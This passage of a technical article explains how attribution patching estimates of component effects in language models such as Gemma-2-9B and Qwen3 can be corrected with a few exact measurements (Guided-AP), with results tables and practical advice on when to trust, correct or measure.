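Each size of change needs its own factor, and no factor can correct errors that differ between interventions, such as the single and joint patches in the two-unit example. Erramilli therefore recommends testing the corrected estimates on interventions not used in the fit, and adding terms for pairs of components only if the error is still too large. Pair terms helped on the names task in GPT-2 small but gave no detectable improvement in a test of refusals in Qwen-2.5-7B.

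### Guided-AP on a single prompt

Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, adds a common amount to the estimates instead of multiplying them. With a budget of 256 exact measurements for the neurons of one layer, it works as follows:

1. Estimate every neuron's effect with attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups and draw eight at random from each.
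3. Patch these 64 neurons and subtract each estimate from its measured effect.
4. Patch the 192 other neurons with the largest estimates.
5. Use the measured effects for all 256 neurons, and add the median difference from step 3 to every other estimate.

Suppose the estimates for five unmeasured neurons need corrections of −0.3, −0.2, −0.2, −0.1 and +0.1. Their absolute errors add up to 0.9. Adding −0.2 to all five estimates reduces the total to 0.5, although it makes the last estimate worse. A shared correction like this helps most when the errors have the same sign and similar sizes.

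Guided-AP had a lower average error than patching only the neurons with the largest estimates for the same amount of time. The error was 17–26% lower in Gemma-2-9B, 11–24% in Qwen3-14B and 14–18% in Qwen3-32B. In the largest model, the 256 measurements covered just 1% of a layer's neurons.

The next table compares several methods on a layer of 14,336 neurons in Gemma-2-9B. The reported error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute effects.

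| Method | Error, names | Seconds | Error, facts | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 | 1.83% | 0.3 |
| Patching the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 | 1.73% | 1.3 |
| One-step HVP on 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 | 1.76% | 18.7 |
| Five-step HVP on 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169 | 1.76% | 169 |
| Integrated gradients on 256 neurons | 1.31% | 147 | 1.76% | 147 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 | 1.23% | 1.3 |
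| Patching every neuron | 0% | 125 | 0% | 53 |

Patching every neuron took less time than applying five-step HVP to 256 of them. In a separate timing on Qwen3-8B, one HVP took about as long as 15 exact measurements. That ratio is partly due to batching, since the measurements ran in batches of 16 and the HVPs ran one at a time.

Plain attribution patching was already accurate here, so Guided-AP's gain is less than one percentage point. Guided-AP also did not help identify the most important neurons, because its main competitor also found nearly all of the ten largest effects. It is useful for estimating the many small effects that would take too long to measure directly.

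Some of the shared error may not come from the gradient. When Zhang and colleagues recalculated the measured effects with a more precise final step, Guided-AP's advantage shrank in all nine combinations of model and task, falling from 17.5% to 8.2% for Qwen3-32B on factual prompts. A rounding error in the clean score would shift every measured effect by the same amount, and applying the same correction to every estimate would reproduce that shift.

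The median correction needs to come from a random sample of neurons. Taking it from the neurons with the largest estimates gave worse results than no correction in eight of nine settings, and nearly doubled the error on the names task in Gemma-2-9B.

### Guided-AP over many prompts

A component's error is often similar across prompts for the same task. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 prompts, averaged the errors for each head, and used these averages to correct the heads' estimated mean effects on 100 new prompts. On factual prompts, this reduced the error by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, without any exact measurements on the new prompts. The 1,600 measurements covered only 13–18% of the heads, and the others kept their original estimates.

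Estimating the mean effects directly from the same measurements gave 6 to 15 times as much error. Effects vary a lot between prompts, so the average of a few measurements is a poor estimate of the mean. The errors of attribution patching vary less between prompts.

On the names task in Qwen2.5-7B, however, the correction raised the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to measuring the heads with the largest estimates on each prompt, which meant that a head's recorded errors came mainly from prompts where its estimate was unusually large. A correction helps only if it has the right sign and is less than twice the size needed. If a head's mean effect needs a correction of 0.1, adding 0.15 improves it, but adding 0.25 makes it worse.

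The learned errors can also guide which heads to patch on later prompts. In projections for an analysis of 10,000 prompts with 16 measurements per prompt, this lowered the error on the names task by 12% in Qwen3-8B but raised it by 29% in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with using the same total compute to patch the heads with the largest estimates. Where correcting mean effects helps, it takes about 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much compute as the initial measurements used.

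### Trust, correct or measure

The right choice depends mainly on how many exact measurements can be run. Whichever method is chosen, a circuit also needs a separate test of its components together, because even the exact effect of patching one component includes interactions with others, as *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* explains.

1. **Enough for every component.** Patch them all. This is often realistic for attention heads, for the neurons of one layer, or for a handful of whole layers.
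2. **Only a few passes per prompt.** Use attribution patching and trust it for a rough ranking of attention head outputs and of neurons patched after their activation function. Treat low estimates for queries and keys as unreliable unless the softmax has been recomputed exactly, as in AtP*. For contributions that have to add up to the total change, use the midpoint gradient or a path average.
3. **A few hundred measurements per prompt.** Spend about a quarter on a random sample that covers large and small estimates, and the rest on the largest estimates. Use half of the sample to fit a common shift or a common factor, and the other half to check whether it lowers the error. If neither does, leave the unmeasured estimates as they are.
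4. **Thousands of prompts for the same task.** Measure each component of interest on randomly chosen prompts, and use its average error to correct its mean effect. Check the result on a few new prompts before applying it to the rest.
5. **An HVP that is already available.** Accept estimates with a low reliability score, unless the network has sharp switches such as ReLUs. Patch the components with high scores. If that is impossible, compare one correction step with several, and do not use the corrected value if they disagree widely.
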